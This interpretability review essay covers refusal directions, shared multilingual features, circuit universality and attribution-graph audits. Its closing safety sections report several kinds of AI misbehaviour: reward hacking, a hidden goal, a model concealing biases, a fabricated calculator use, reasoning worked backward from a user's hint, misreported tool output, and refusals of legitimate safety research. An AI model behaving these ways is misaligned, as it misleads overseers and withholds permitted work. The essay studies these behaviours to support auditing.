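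Finding several directions that control refusal does not by itself show that a model has several mechanisms. In a hypothetical model, a harmful request raises activity by 2 along each of two perpendicular directions, and the model refuses when the two values add up to more than 3. A harmful request scores 4. Removing either direction lowers the score to 2, so the model no longer refuses, and adding 4 along either one makes it refuse a harmless request that had scored 0. The average difference between harmful and harmless requests lies diagonally between the two directions, and removing or adding it has the same effects. So this model has three directions that control refusal but only one rule for refusing. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also tested whether directions affect one another as activity passes through the model, and they report some that are independent in this stricter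 sense.

In October 2026, Wang, Miehling and colleagues, in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions are enough. Let $S(k)$ be the share of responses in which an intervention on $k$ directions has the intended effect and leaves the text coherent. They say that a behaviour needs $t$ directions if

$$S(k+1) \ge S(k) \;\text{ for } k < t, \qquad S(k) \approx S(t) \;\text{ for } k \ge t.$$

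Control should improve, or at least not get worse, up to $t$ directions and then level off. The tests used one, two, three and five directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was enough in both models, and adding more helped little.

They also extracted directions with three statistical methods. All three gave effective control in the Qwen model, and two did in the Llama model. Principal component analysis failed in Llama, possibly because it first subtracts the average difference, which is the direction Arditi and colleagues used.

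These results largely remove the conflict for refusals of harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction can be enough, and Wollschläger and colleagues showed that many different directions are available. Both can be true of the same model, as in the invented example. Researchers still disagree about whether some of those directions belong to separate mechanisms, and counting how many directions are enough cannot settle that.

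### Refusals that have nothing to do with harm

Models also decline for reasons other than harm, such as a lack of information, as with the default "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If one direction represented refusal in general, it should control refusals like these too. Wang and colleagues gave their two models harmless questions with an instruction to refuse everything. Removing the directions they had found using harmful requests did little to stop the models from refusing.

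They then looked for directions specific to general refusal by comparing refusals and helpful responses to the same harmless questions. Removing even five of these directions had little effect in the Llama model. In the Qwen model, it changed the refusals but made much of the text incoherent. Wang and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a much richer structure. But the contrast with safety refusal may partly reflect their procedure. They measured the safety directions at the end of a request, before the model had answered, and the general ones at the end of a finished response, when the model's activity may reflect what it has just written more than the decision to decline.

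*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Refusals for safety and content policy reasons had similar directions, while refusals because the model lacked an ability or the request was unclear had directions further away. Adding any of the directions had much the same effect of increasing every kind of refusal, including unnecessary ones. Removing directions left other components of refusal in place. The paper explains this pattern by proposing that all the kinds share a core of refusal features, and that each kind also has features that shape the style of the refusal.

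Adding a direction is therefore a poor way to tell refusal mechanisms apart, since adding any of them can activate the part the mechanisms share. Removing a direction is more informative because it shows which refusals don't depend on it. By this test, the direction found by comparing harmful with harmless requests seems to matter mainly when harm is the reason for refusing, and it does not control refusal in general.

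### Recognising harm without declining

If a model recognises harm and refuses in separate stages, it should sometimes do one without the other. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found this separation in Llama and Qwen models by comparing two positions in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, the models' activity clustered by whether the instruction was harmful. At the special tokens after it, the activity clustered by whether the model would refuse, which did not always match whether the instruction was harmful.

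The researchers then extracted a direction from each position. Boosting either direction could make a model refuse, so the researchers could not distinguish them by refusals alone. They therefore designed a task that reverses the usual link between a harmful request and a negative reply, and found that the two directions pushed the model towards opposite answers. This is stronger evidence of two distinct signals than the difference in position, because a single signal copied from one token to the next should have the same effect wherever researchers extract it.

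*HARC* (2026) compared the two directions across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and found that they diverge most in the late layers. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* studied six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models that reason in writing before they answer. It found that harmfulness was readable throughout the reasoning, while the MLP layers pushed strongly towards refusal at the start of the answer. A model can thus represent a request as harmful some time before it begins to decline. Lindsey and colleagues also traced a case in which safety training failed because the harmful concept formed too late.

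These findings complicate Lindsey and colleagues' suggestion that the direction in earlier work represents harm. Arditi and colleagues took their direction from the tokens after the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues find refusal represented. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "harmful request" features are also often active after the request, on the line breaks before the assistant's turn. Yet Wang and colleagues' results show that a direction extracted in a similar way has little effect on refusals unrelated to harm. The direction probably represents an intermediate stage, at which the model treats a request as one to decline because it is harmful. The "harmful request" features have this role in the graph, between the danger of the gas and the words of the refusal.

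Models can also lose the ability to write many kinds of harmful content while still recognising and explaining it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found this by removing selected parameters from models.

A model that recognises harm does not always refuse. A later study on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for this research, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku withholds a correct answer by giving a wrong one. The study pairs each of 129 two-answer questions with a statement that the user means harm.

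### How close refusal comes to a general law

The evidence for a mechanism shared across models is stronger for refusal than for planning, which differs between models of similar size, or for declining by default, which some models hardly do. Several groups using different methods have found that a direction derived from harmful and harmless requests controls refusal. The finding holds across five model families and a fortyfold range of sizes. At least two groups have separated recognising harm from declining, and the suppression experiments in Claude 3.5 Haiku also suggest that the two are separate.

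So far, only the rule about where researchers can intervene generalises, and it reveals little about the steps that lead to that point. None of these studies of open models traces how features for particular dangers feed a general "harmful request" group, so that part of the account rests on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The steps in addition are better understood, because researchers have identified individual neurons in an open model and shown what each group of them computes. The evidence on refusal also comes mostly from Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and *Minionese* (2026) points out that the original result was for requests in English. Arditi and colleagues warn that the original result may not hold for larger or proprietary models.

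Models might also resemble one another here because of similar training rather than any deeper principle. Developers have tended to train refusal with examples of harmful requests and stock apologies, which could produce a similar shortcut in each model. A developer who taught a model to explain a danger and offer a safe alternative might get a different mechanism, perhaps one in which the warning features are no longer inhibited.

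Repeating the bleach and ammonia experiment in other models would be a good test of the longer chain, because the chain predicts what a model will write as well as whether it will refuse. If an open model has the same stages, suppressing its "harmful request" features should produce something like a safety announcement, while suppressing its knowledge of the gas should produce an advertisement.

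## From single cases to general claims about models

Case studies could support general claims about models if researchers found the same mechanism on many prompts, the same parts in many mechanisms, or the same mechanism in many models. Lindsey and colleagues tried to look beyond individual prompts when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles different languages.

### The same sentence in three languages

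"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" studies a prompt about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three attribution graphs have much the same structure. Features for smallness and for opposites, which are active in all three languages, lead to features for largeness. Other features track the prompt's language, partly from its opening quotation marks, and help the model choose the word for "large" in that language.

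The researchers then changed the operation (finding an opposite), the word and the language separately. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the smallness features with English features for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

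The swap required activating the synonym features at six times their normal strength. It began to work at about four times in all three languages, which is modest further evidence that the languages share this part of the circuit.

The languages share only some of the model's features. Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning. The shared "say large" features also raise the probability of English words more directly than that of French or Chinese words. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the concepts are multilingual but English is the default for output.

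### Measuring the overlap

To find out whether such sharing is common, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each layer, they recorded the set of features active anywhere in a paragraph and the set active in its translation. If these sets are $A$ and $B$, their overlap is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

or the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an English paragraph activates 10 features and its French translation activates 8, of which 6 are the same. Together they activate 12 different features, so the overlap is 6/12, or 0.5. An unrelated French paragraph might also activate 8 features but share only 2 with the English one, for an overlap of 2/16, or 0.125. The researchers made this second comparison as a baseline, because some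 features are active on almost any text.

Translations of the same text shared the most features in the middle layers, while features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language. The overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

This survey covers far more text than the three prompts, but it supports a narrower claim. It shows that the same features are active on translations, but the researchers tested only in individual cases whether the model uses them in the same way. The finding that overlap grows with model size also comes from only two models. However, the measure may understate sharing, because a transcoder can split one concept into several features that appear unrelated.

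Harrasse and colleagues looked for the same pattern in open models and controlled the training data. They trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They then scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages:

$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

Here $p_l$ is the share of the feature's active passages that are in language $l$. A feature scores 0 if it is active in only one language, about 0.43 if it is equally active in two, and 1 if it is equally active in all five.

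Scores were low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the end, whatever the mixture of languages. The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.2-1B and in a model trained on equal amounts of the four other languages and no English. A shared middle stage therefore does not depend on English being dominant or present in the training data.

Harrasse and colleagues call this stage an architectural property, but it was absent from their 4-layer model. They suggest that a model needs a minimum size to develop it. The 4-layer model also learned from simple children's stories instead of web text, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of size and training data. The study still makes the multilingual case one of the better supported in the catalogue, because it tests a general pattern in models that differ in a known way.

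### One task can use several circuits

A survey can also show that a mechanism is less general than it seemed. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, examined addition in Gemma-2-2B, using numbers of one to eight digits. This gave 64 kinds of sum, such as a three-digit number plus a five-digit one. For each kind, Sun measured how much the model's error increased when he disrupted a single connection between its parts:

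$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(M_{\{e\}}(x),\, y\big) - L\big(M(x),\, y\big)\right]$$

$M(x)$ is the model's answer to problem $x$, $M_{\{e\}}(x)$ is its answer with connection $e$ disrupted, $y$ is the right answer, and $L$ measures the error. Sun ranked the model's connections, about 79,000 in total, by this score and compared the rankings for different kinds of sum.

The number of addition circuits in the model depends on how much similarity a researcher requires before counting two kinds of sum as using the same circuit. If their rankings must have a correlation of at least 0.6, the model has about five families of addition circuits, including one for numbers of equal length and another for sums whose first number is longer. If the threshold is 0.4, all 64 kinds of sum belong to one family.

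The differences seem to affect behaviour. The model was generally more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Sun's evidence that different circuits cause these errors is correlational, but it is a good reason not to assume that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds eight-digit numbers the way it adds 36 and 59.

### Parts that recur in different graphs

Mechanisms for different behaviours might still have parts in common. Lindsey and colleagues list ten patterns that they noticed across many graphs.

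| Recurring pattern | Description or example |
|---|---|
| Input, abstract and output features | Paths usually run from features for words, through features for concepts, to features for possible next words |
| Convergent paths and shortcuts | "Dallas" supports "Austin" both directly and through "Texas" |
| Smeared features | One feature is active on several neighbouring tokens, usually with similar connections |
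| Long-range connections | A feature for an equals sign in the first layer directly promotes simple numbers as output |
| Special tokens | Line breaks and punctuation hold information that the model uses later |
| Default circuits | "Can't answer" features are active unless something inhibits them |
| Early attention | The model fetches information from earlier tokens in early layers and does most of the remaining work at the last token |
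| Features with several facets | A feature for Texas law contributes only its link with Texas |
| Confidence reduction | Some late features make the likely next word less likely |
| "Boring" circuits | Some features merely register that a prompt is about numbers and favour a number as the answer |

Some of these patterns probably have little to do with Claude in particular. Any model that reads and writes tokens has to convert words into something it can compute with and then back into words. The method also contributes to these patterns, because cross-layer transcoders make long-range connections more prominent.

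Default circuits and storage on special tokens are more informative, because a transformer could work without them. They also seem less universal. Few of the open models in the rhyme studies depend on the line break, and some models rarely decline to answer by default.

### What feedforward loops can tell us

The convergent paths in these graphs resemble a feedforward loop, a pattern from biology in which A affects C both directly and through B. Biologists call a pattern a motif if it occurs much more often in a network than in random networks of the same kind.

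An informal analysis from February 2026 counted every pattern of three connected nodes in 99 public attribution graphs, on subjects from arithmetic to safety. For each graph, it made 1,000 random versions that kept the number of connections at every node and their direction from earlier to later layers. It then calculated

$$Z = \frac{N_{\text{graph}} - \overline{N}_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}$$

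which expresses how far the real count lies above the random average, in standard deviations. If a graph had 500 loops and its random versions averaged 300 with a standard deviation of 8, $Z$ would be 25. Feedforward loops were more common than chance in all 99 graphs, with an average $Z$ of 25.7. The overall profile of patterns was also very similar for different subjects.

These results confirm that convergent paths are common in attribution graphs, but they don't show that the loops share a function. *Topological Generalizations of network motifs* describes the feedforward loop in gene regulation as a persistence detector, which ignores a brief activating signal but responds quickly when a signal stops. This function depends on time, whereas each feature in an attribution graph has a single fixed value at each token.

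The same motif also occurs in networks that do very different things. *On the Role of Triadic Substructures in Complex Networks* (2016) mentions the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and links between political blogs. A count for a whole network can also mislead. *Node-Specific Triad Pattern Mining for Complex-Network Analysis* (2014) found that in two gene-regulation networks the loop was a motif because of a few nodes, and most nodes played no part in it.

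Many of the feedforward loops in language models may have a simpler explanation. Features with related meanings tend to affect one another, so if "Dallas" promotes "Texas" and "Texas" promotes "Austin", a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" is likely. Random rewiring removes this relation between meanings, so the real graph will contain more loops than the random ones even if the loops have no special function. A graph for the Dallas question and one for a refused request about a bomb both had many of these loops, so their abundance is little help in predicting what a model will do.

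### When two circuits count as the same

Comparing models requires a standard for when two circuits count as the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes weak universality, in which models develop similar algorithms but may represent them differently, from strong universality, which would let detailed findings and methods transfer more readily. Whether two circuits match depends on the level of detail at which they are compared, as with the "clock" and "pizza" networks for addition.

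Trott proposes five ways in which circuits in two models can correspond:

- *Function:* parts of both models do the same job. Trott considers this the minimum requirement.
- *Position:* the parts are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- *Development:* they appear at a similar point in training.
- *Relations:* they interact with other parts of the model in similar ways.
- *Configuration:* they occupy a similar region or form a similar structure in the model's weights or activity.

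He tested timing and position on attention heads that look at the immediately preceding token. He used four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each size has nine versions trained from different random seeds, which set the starting weights among other things. For a text of $n$ tokens, he scored each head by

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\, i-1)$$

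where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the share of attention that head $h$ gives from token $i$ to the one before it. A score of 0.8 means that the head directs 80% of its attention to the preceding token on average.

These heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in nearly every case. The strongest score in each model changed very similarly over training, with an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size trained from different seeds and 0.95 between models of different sizes. High correlations are easy to obtain because all the curves start low, rise and level off, so the shared time of emergence is better evidence of similarity. In larger models the heads appeared slightly earlier, developed faster and reached higher scores.

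The heads' position was much less consistent. In the smallest models, for example, the heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. Trott measured only the heads' attention patterns, so he did not establish that the heads had the same effect on the models' predictions.

Features are also hard to compare across models, because two models can represent the same concepts in different directions. Suppose "Texas" is the direction (1, 0) and "capital" is (0, 1) in one model, while in another they are (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Each concept's two directions have a cosine similarity of zero, but rotating the first model's directions 90 degrees counterclockwise gives the second model's. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that a rotation also aligns features from models trained with different random seeds, both in a two-layer toy model and in Pythia-70m. It predicts that after this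 rotation, tools that use a model's activations will transfer between models better than tools that use its weights.

In the invented example, a suitable rotation had to exist, because there were only two pairs of directions and the angle was the same within each pair. A convincing test would fit the rotation on some features and check it on others.

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares how heads distribute their attention over tokens. This requires no rotation because these distributions have the same meaning in every model. The paper also warns that transcoders and sparse autoencoders do not produce one canonical set of concepts, even when they reproduce a model's activity well. Two Claude models could therefore appear to have different features only because researchers trained their transcoders separately.

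Even on a single model, a common automated method finds substantially different circuits when researchers rerun it on the same kind of examples, according to evidence cited in *Certified Circuits* (2026). The paper's own procedure is much more stable, with an average overlap of 0.973 between runs, by the same measure as in the multilingual study. That figure is for repeated searches of the same image model, not for models trained from different seeds. Researchers need to know how much circuits vary between runs on the same model before they can attribute a difference between two circuits to the models.

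### Induction heads

The mechanism with the best claim to generality is probably the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a sequence it has seen before. After reading *Mara Quill opened the door. Mara*, a model can predict "Quill" even if the name is invented. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) divides the process into three steps:

1. At "Quill", a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and records that "Mara" came before.
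2. At the second "Mara", the induction head looks for a position with a matching record and finds "Quill".
3. The head copies "Quill" to the output.

Researchers have found induction heads in models of various sizes. Trott notes that these heads develop similarly during training and tend to occur at similar relative depths. They also have the same relation to an earlier head in every model, but this is partly true by definition, because a head must be paired with such an earlier head to count as part of an induction circuit.

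Trott suggests that induction heads are so widespread because they operate on tokens, the units the model processes, and directly help predict the next one. Most case studies concern behaviours less directly linked to next-token prediction. For instance, a model's default tendency to decline questions about people it doesn't recognise depends on how its developer finetunes it. We should therefore be careful about using induction heads as evidence that more complex mechanisms will also carry over to other models.

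Researchers have linked induction heads to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt, but they disagree about how directly the heads are involved. More generally, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) summarizes, some circuits are universal, but many are specific to a model or task.

### Counting the characters in a line

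A more recent attempt to reproduce a finding from Claude in other models had mixed results. In 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that a Claude model reading text with lines of fixed width tracks how many characters have passed since the last line break, which helps it predict the next one. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) describes a search for the same behaviour and representation in five families of open models.

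The T-Tech researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents into lines of up to 150 characters and checked whether each model predicted the line breaks. They also trained linear probes on each layer to predict the number of characters since the last break. The table shows the share of the variation in this count that the best probe explained, where 1 would be perfect.

| Model | Correct line breaks | Best probe score | Layer of best probe |
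|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.3% to 19.7%, depending on size | 0.363 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |

Most of the newer models can do the task, but size alone does not explain which ones. Pythia-410m did far better than the largest GPT-2 model, which is several times its size. T-Tech suggests that the composition and formatting of the training data matter more than size. The original study found the clearest signal in very early layers, but in the open models the signal was never clearest in the first two layers.

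In Llama, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, the researchers also found sparse-autoencoder features that respond most strongly at particular positions in the line. Different features respond to different positions, so the models seem to use a set of position detectors rather than a single counter. The features are less clear in GPT-2, as we might expect from its poor performance.

The researchers used principal component analysis to reduce the models' activity to a few dimensions, and the average for each position traced a curve that resembled a helix. The curve turned clockwise in some models and anticlockwise in others, which they treat as a difference between models. But principal component analysis assigns the direction of each axis arbitrarily, and reversing one axis reverses the turn, so this probably isn't a real difference between the models.

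A probe recovers the position in the line slightly more accurately from the smaller of the two Pythia models, but the larger one predicts many more line breaks correctly. The smaller model may have the information without using it well. T-Tech did no interventions, so its results support the claim that many models represent this position, but not the claim that they use it through the same steps as the original study's model.

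### What a finished model can hide

Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard's Kempner Institute, thinks most interpretability research pays too little attention to how models develop. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she points out that small events early in training can permanently change how a model develops. A finding about one trained model may therefore not hold for another, even if the same developer trained both with the same design and data.

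Saphra also warns that a structure in a finished model may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. Some image-recognition networks have neurons that respond strongly to only one class of image, such as cats. Networks perform better when researchers prevent these neurons from forming, even though they look essential. Even disabling a part to test its importance can mislead, because doing so may damage the model by disturbing everything connected to that part.

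The essay *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* discusses masked language models, which predict words hidden in a sentence. Some of their attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. Removing these heads harms a model more than removing other heads, so a researcher doing a case study might conclude that they explain how the model handles grammar.

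Saphra and her colleagues compared 25 models trained from different seeds and found no significant correlation between this kind of attention and grammatical ability. They then followed models during training and found that the specialised attention appeared suddenly after about 20,000 steps, and that grammatical ability improved right after it. Grammatical ability stayed poor when they suppressed the attention throughout training, and both changes came earlier when they encouraged it.

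So the structure seems to help models acquire grammar, although its strength in a finished model does not predict how good that model's grammar is. Neither the original case study nor the comparison of finished models could have revealed that it helps. This is a strong reason to study training, at least when the aim is to explain why a mechanism exists or to predict whether another model will have one.

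A lack of evidence from training is a weaker objection to claims about a single model. If activating California features makes Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento", then those features can affect the answer, however they arose. In *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, Saphra accepts that some simple claims need no evidence from training. She asks researchers to repeat an analysis at several intermediate checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training.

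This is easy for open models with public checkpoints, such as Pythia. Outsiders cannot do it for proprietary models, and Saphra says that even companies that give some access to a model's internals rarely share checkpoints or more than one training run. *Position* (2026) argues that even in research on open models, a circuit found in GPT-2 Small may not exist in GPT-2 Medium, or in GPT-2 Small trained from another seed, and that usually nobody has checked.

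### Starting from theory or controlled training

Some researchers prefer to begin with general principles, as physicists often do. Temperature and pressure usefully describe a gas without describing every molecule, and these researchers hope to find a few quantities that do the same for a language model. They point to evidence that different networks follow similar paths during training and that simple linear maps can align their representations.

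The Platonic representation hypothesis, one principle of this kind, predicts that larger models trained on more data will represent the world in increasingly similar ways. The larger Pythia models in Trott's study developed their previous-token heads on more similar schedules, which is consistent with the hypothesis but also has simpler explanations. Similar representations would not guarantee similar circuits, since two models could use the same features in different ways.

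Critics of the physics approach reply that safety failures are often local. One unusual sentence can sometimes get a model to answer a harmful request, and researchers probably could not predict this from a quantity averaged over the whole model. To prevent such failures, they also need quantities they can change easily and predictably.

Controlled training offers a more immediate benefit because it lets researchers change one possible cause at a time. Harrasse and colleagues trained a model without English, so they could rule out the dominance of English as the cause of shared concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* reports experiments on induction heads showing that having more classes to recognise slows the learning of the search step. Researchers can usually afford such experiments only on small models, so they still have to check whether the results hold for large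 ones.

### The global workspace claim

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic made a much broader claim than those in the 2025 case studies. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* takes its central idea from a theory that most processing in the human brain is automatic, but a small part of it becomes available for speech, deliberate reasoning and other uses.

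The researchers looked for a similar division in Claude with the Jacobian lens. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that this tool measures how internal activity affects later output, averaged over many contexts, to identify concepts the model is ready to put into words. Unlike an attribution graph, it is therefore not tied to one prompt. The researchers call the set of representations it finds the J-space and report that it has all five properties they expect of a workspace.

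One of these properties is flexible use. Once "France" is active in the J-space, for example, Claude can use it to name the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost more complex abilities. If these results hold up, they describe a general division of labour inside the model, which no collection of separate circuits had established.

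The claim also suggests a way to connect the 2025 cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku could add 36 and 59 but misdescribed how it did so. If the workspace account is right, the model's estimate of the sum and its calculation of the last digit should lie outside the J-space, while steps that a model can report accurately should appear in it. This prediction could fail, so testing it would be more informative than finding more examples that fit the account.

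Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare the results with the neuroscientific theory. They wrote their commentary after several exchanges with Jack Lindsey, while the Anthropic team was revising its report, partly in response to their questions. These exchanges probably improved the experiments, but they also mean that the commentary falls short of an independent replication.

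Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so others can at least apply the tool elsewhere. A claim about language models in general would require showing that the J-space has the same five properties in models from several companies, which is much harder than reproducing one example. *J-Space* also points out that the findings do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

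### Keeping up with new models

The main case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared five months after its release. A finding about one model loses much of its practical value when people move to its successor, unless researchers have reason to think the successor works the same way.

It is unclear whether anyone has repeated one of the 2025 cases on a frontier model released in 2026. The attempts to find rhyme planning and character counting in other models used open ones, most of them much smaller than the leading proprietary models. AI companies may have repeated some cases on their own models without publishing the results. The workspace paper makes a new claim with a new tool, so it doesn't count as a repeat of an earlier case.

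Anthropic is well placed to make such comparisons because it has the weights of successive Claude models and knows how it trained them. Addition would be a practical first case. Researchers could use the same 10,000 sums to test whether a newer model also has features for approximate sums and last digits, even if its transcoder divides them up differently. They could then apply Trott's standard for progress, a classification of models that predicts, before anyone checks, which pairs will share a mechanism and in what respect.

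## What the case studies have given to safety work

In a safety audit, investigators look for problems that a model's ordinary answers may not reveal, such as a hidden goal. Two cases in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" come close to such an audit. In one, Lindsey and colleagues compared the reasoning Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote with the steps in its attribution graphs. In the other, they traced the effects of a goal that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

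### Honest, invented and backward working

Models often write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. People can check this text for signs of trouble, but the check is useful only if the text matches how the model reaches its answer. In the cases below, the written reasoning came before the answer, unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of addition, which it gave afterward.

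One problem required the square root of 0.64. The graph shows the model taking the square root of 64, which agrees with its written working. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the graph shows no sign of a calculation. The researchers call this bullshitting, in Frankfurt's sense of making up an answer without regard for the truth.

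On a third prompt, the model again needed the cosine, which it then had to multiply by 5. This time the user mentioned having worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8. In the graph, features for the user's 4 and for dividing by 5 lead to features for 0.8. The model had worked backwards and chosen a cosine that would produce the user's answer. (The cosine of 23,423 radians is in fact about 0.76.)

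The model moved away from 0.8 when the researchers inhibited these features. When they changed the answer the user suggested, the model's reasoning on the cosine problem consistently ended at the new suggestion, but on the square-root problem it always ended at the right answer, despite some second-guessing.

Changing the hint, which doesn't require looking inside the model, would have been enough to show that the user's answer was influencing the result. The graph also shows how it did so, through a division that the model never wrote down. The graph does not explain why the model used the hint, because the method freezes attention. The evidence that the calculation was invented is weaker, because it depends on something being absent from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have done work they could not see, such as favouring values near 1 or −1, which are the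 most common for a cosine.

### A model trained to please its graders

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores its responses. Reward models have flaws, and a model in training can learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues deliberately produced such a model. Its training data included text about a fictional Oxford study that listed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They trained it to exploit some of the listed biases and penalised it for mentioning them.

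The model also began to exploit biases on the list that nobody had trained it to exploit. For example, it added a verse about the poem it had just written. This suggests that it had learned a general strategy for getting high scores from reward models, not just a set of separate habits.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model, using only general text and the text about the fictional study. In this training text, one feature was active almost only where the study or the biases were mentioned. The researchers then wrote 100 short questions and statements and gave each to the model twice, once as a user's message to an assistant and once as plain text. The feature was active on all 100 messages but on only one of the plain texts, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, which relates to one of the biases. Five similar features were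 active on between 19% and 100% of the messages and on at most 3% of the plain texts.

The contrast is striking because the transcoder's training text contained no dialogues. The researchers conclude that the model's training had tied the idea of reward-model biases to the assistant character, so the idea was present whatever the user asked.

They then inhibited the bias features on particular prompts. The probability of the extra verse fell from about 48% to 12%. After a list of law schools, the model without this intervention told the user to call 911 in 42% of 50 responses and urged the user to vote in 56%. With the features inhibited, these figures fell to 6% and 0%.

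The chocolate bias was different because the model had been trained on it directly. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate", but most of the support for that answer came from general cooking features rather than the bias features. Inhibiting the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". A hidden goal can therefore leave habits that partly work without it, and removing the goal might not remove all of them.

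In both cases the researchers knew what to look for. In one they had a clear guess about the written reasoning, and in the other they knew the hidden goal and the text that had introduced it. An auditor of an ordinary model would have millions of features to search and no such clue. Lindsey and colleagues suggest starting with features that are active in nearly every dialogue and rarely elsewhere, which an auditor could list without knowing the goal. That list would presumably include many harmless features, so someone would still have to recognise the suspicious one.

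Blind exercises are better evidence for audits than the graphs of the known goal. Marks and colleagues had other researchers try to discover the model's goal without being told it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a blind exercise in which one team planted a problem in a model and several others tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, and some of them made productive use of interpretability tools, but Amodei does not say how much the tools improved a team's chances.

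### An answer the tool never gave

Developers now publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports the clearest use of an attribution graph in a safety assessment. An automated audit had found that the model sometimes misreported the output of software tools. In one test, the correct answer to a mathematics problem was 491, but a tool returned 492, and the model claimed that the tool had returned 491.

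The graph suggested a more ordinary explanation than the deliberate lie the researchers had suspected because features for deception were active. One route drew on the tool's output and promoted 492, and a stronger route drew on an answer the model had already worked out while reading the problem. The first route is marked by features for numbers ending in 92 and the second by features for numbers ending in 91, much like the last-digit features in the addition case.

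Features for deception and error also became active after the model wrote 491. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a version of Claude trained to describe internal activity in words, which described the assistant as about to give a deceptive response. Anthropic concludes that the model wrote 491 because it looked back at its earlier work, and then recognised that its report was misleading.

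The behaviour was already known, but the graph changed the explanation for it. This matters because a deliberate lie would call for a different remedy. Anthropic reports no intervention on either route, so by the standard of the 2025 cases the explanation is still a hypothesis. An easy test would be to give the model problems it cannot solve on its own. If the explanation is right, the model should then report what the tool returned.

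Anthropic also tried the activation oracle on the couplet about the carrot. At the line break, the oracle predicted a punchline about a rabbit. This hints that a newer and larger Claude model has the rhyme word available at the same position where Claude 3.5 Haiku does. But the oracle could have inferred the rabbit from the carrot, and without an intervention nobody knows whether the model uses this information to write the next line.

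### Refusals and suspected tests

According to the same card, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that earlier Claude models often refused to help with safety research. On Anthropic's own test, the refusal rate fell from around 60% in those models to 14% in Claude Opus 4.6.

In one of the remaining refusals, a user wanted to make safety tests more realistic so that models could not recognise them. The model objected that this would undermine safety tests. The objection made so little sense that the researchers wondered whether it was a cover story. Features for harmful and deceptive requests were active on the user's message, before the model had begun to reply. This resembles the "harmful request" stage in Claude 3.5 Haiku and suggests that the model refused because it mistook the request for a harmful one. The researchers examined these features in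 refusals that remained after Anthropic had tried to reduce them, so the features probably did not guide that reduction.

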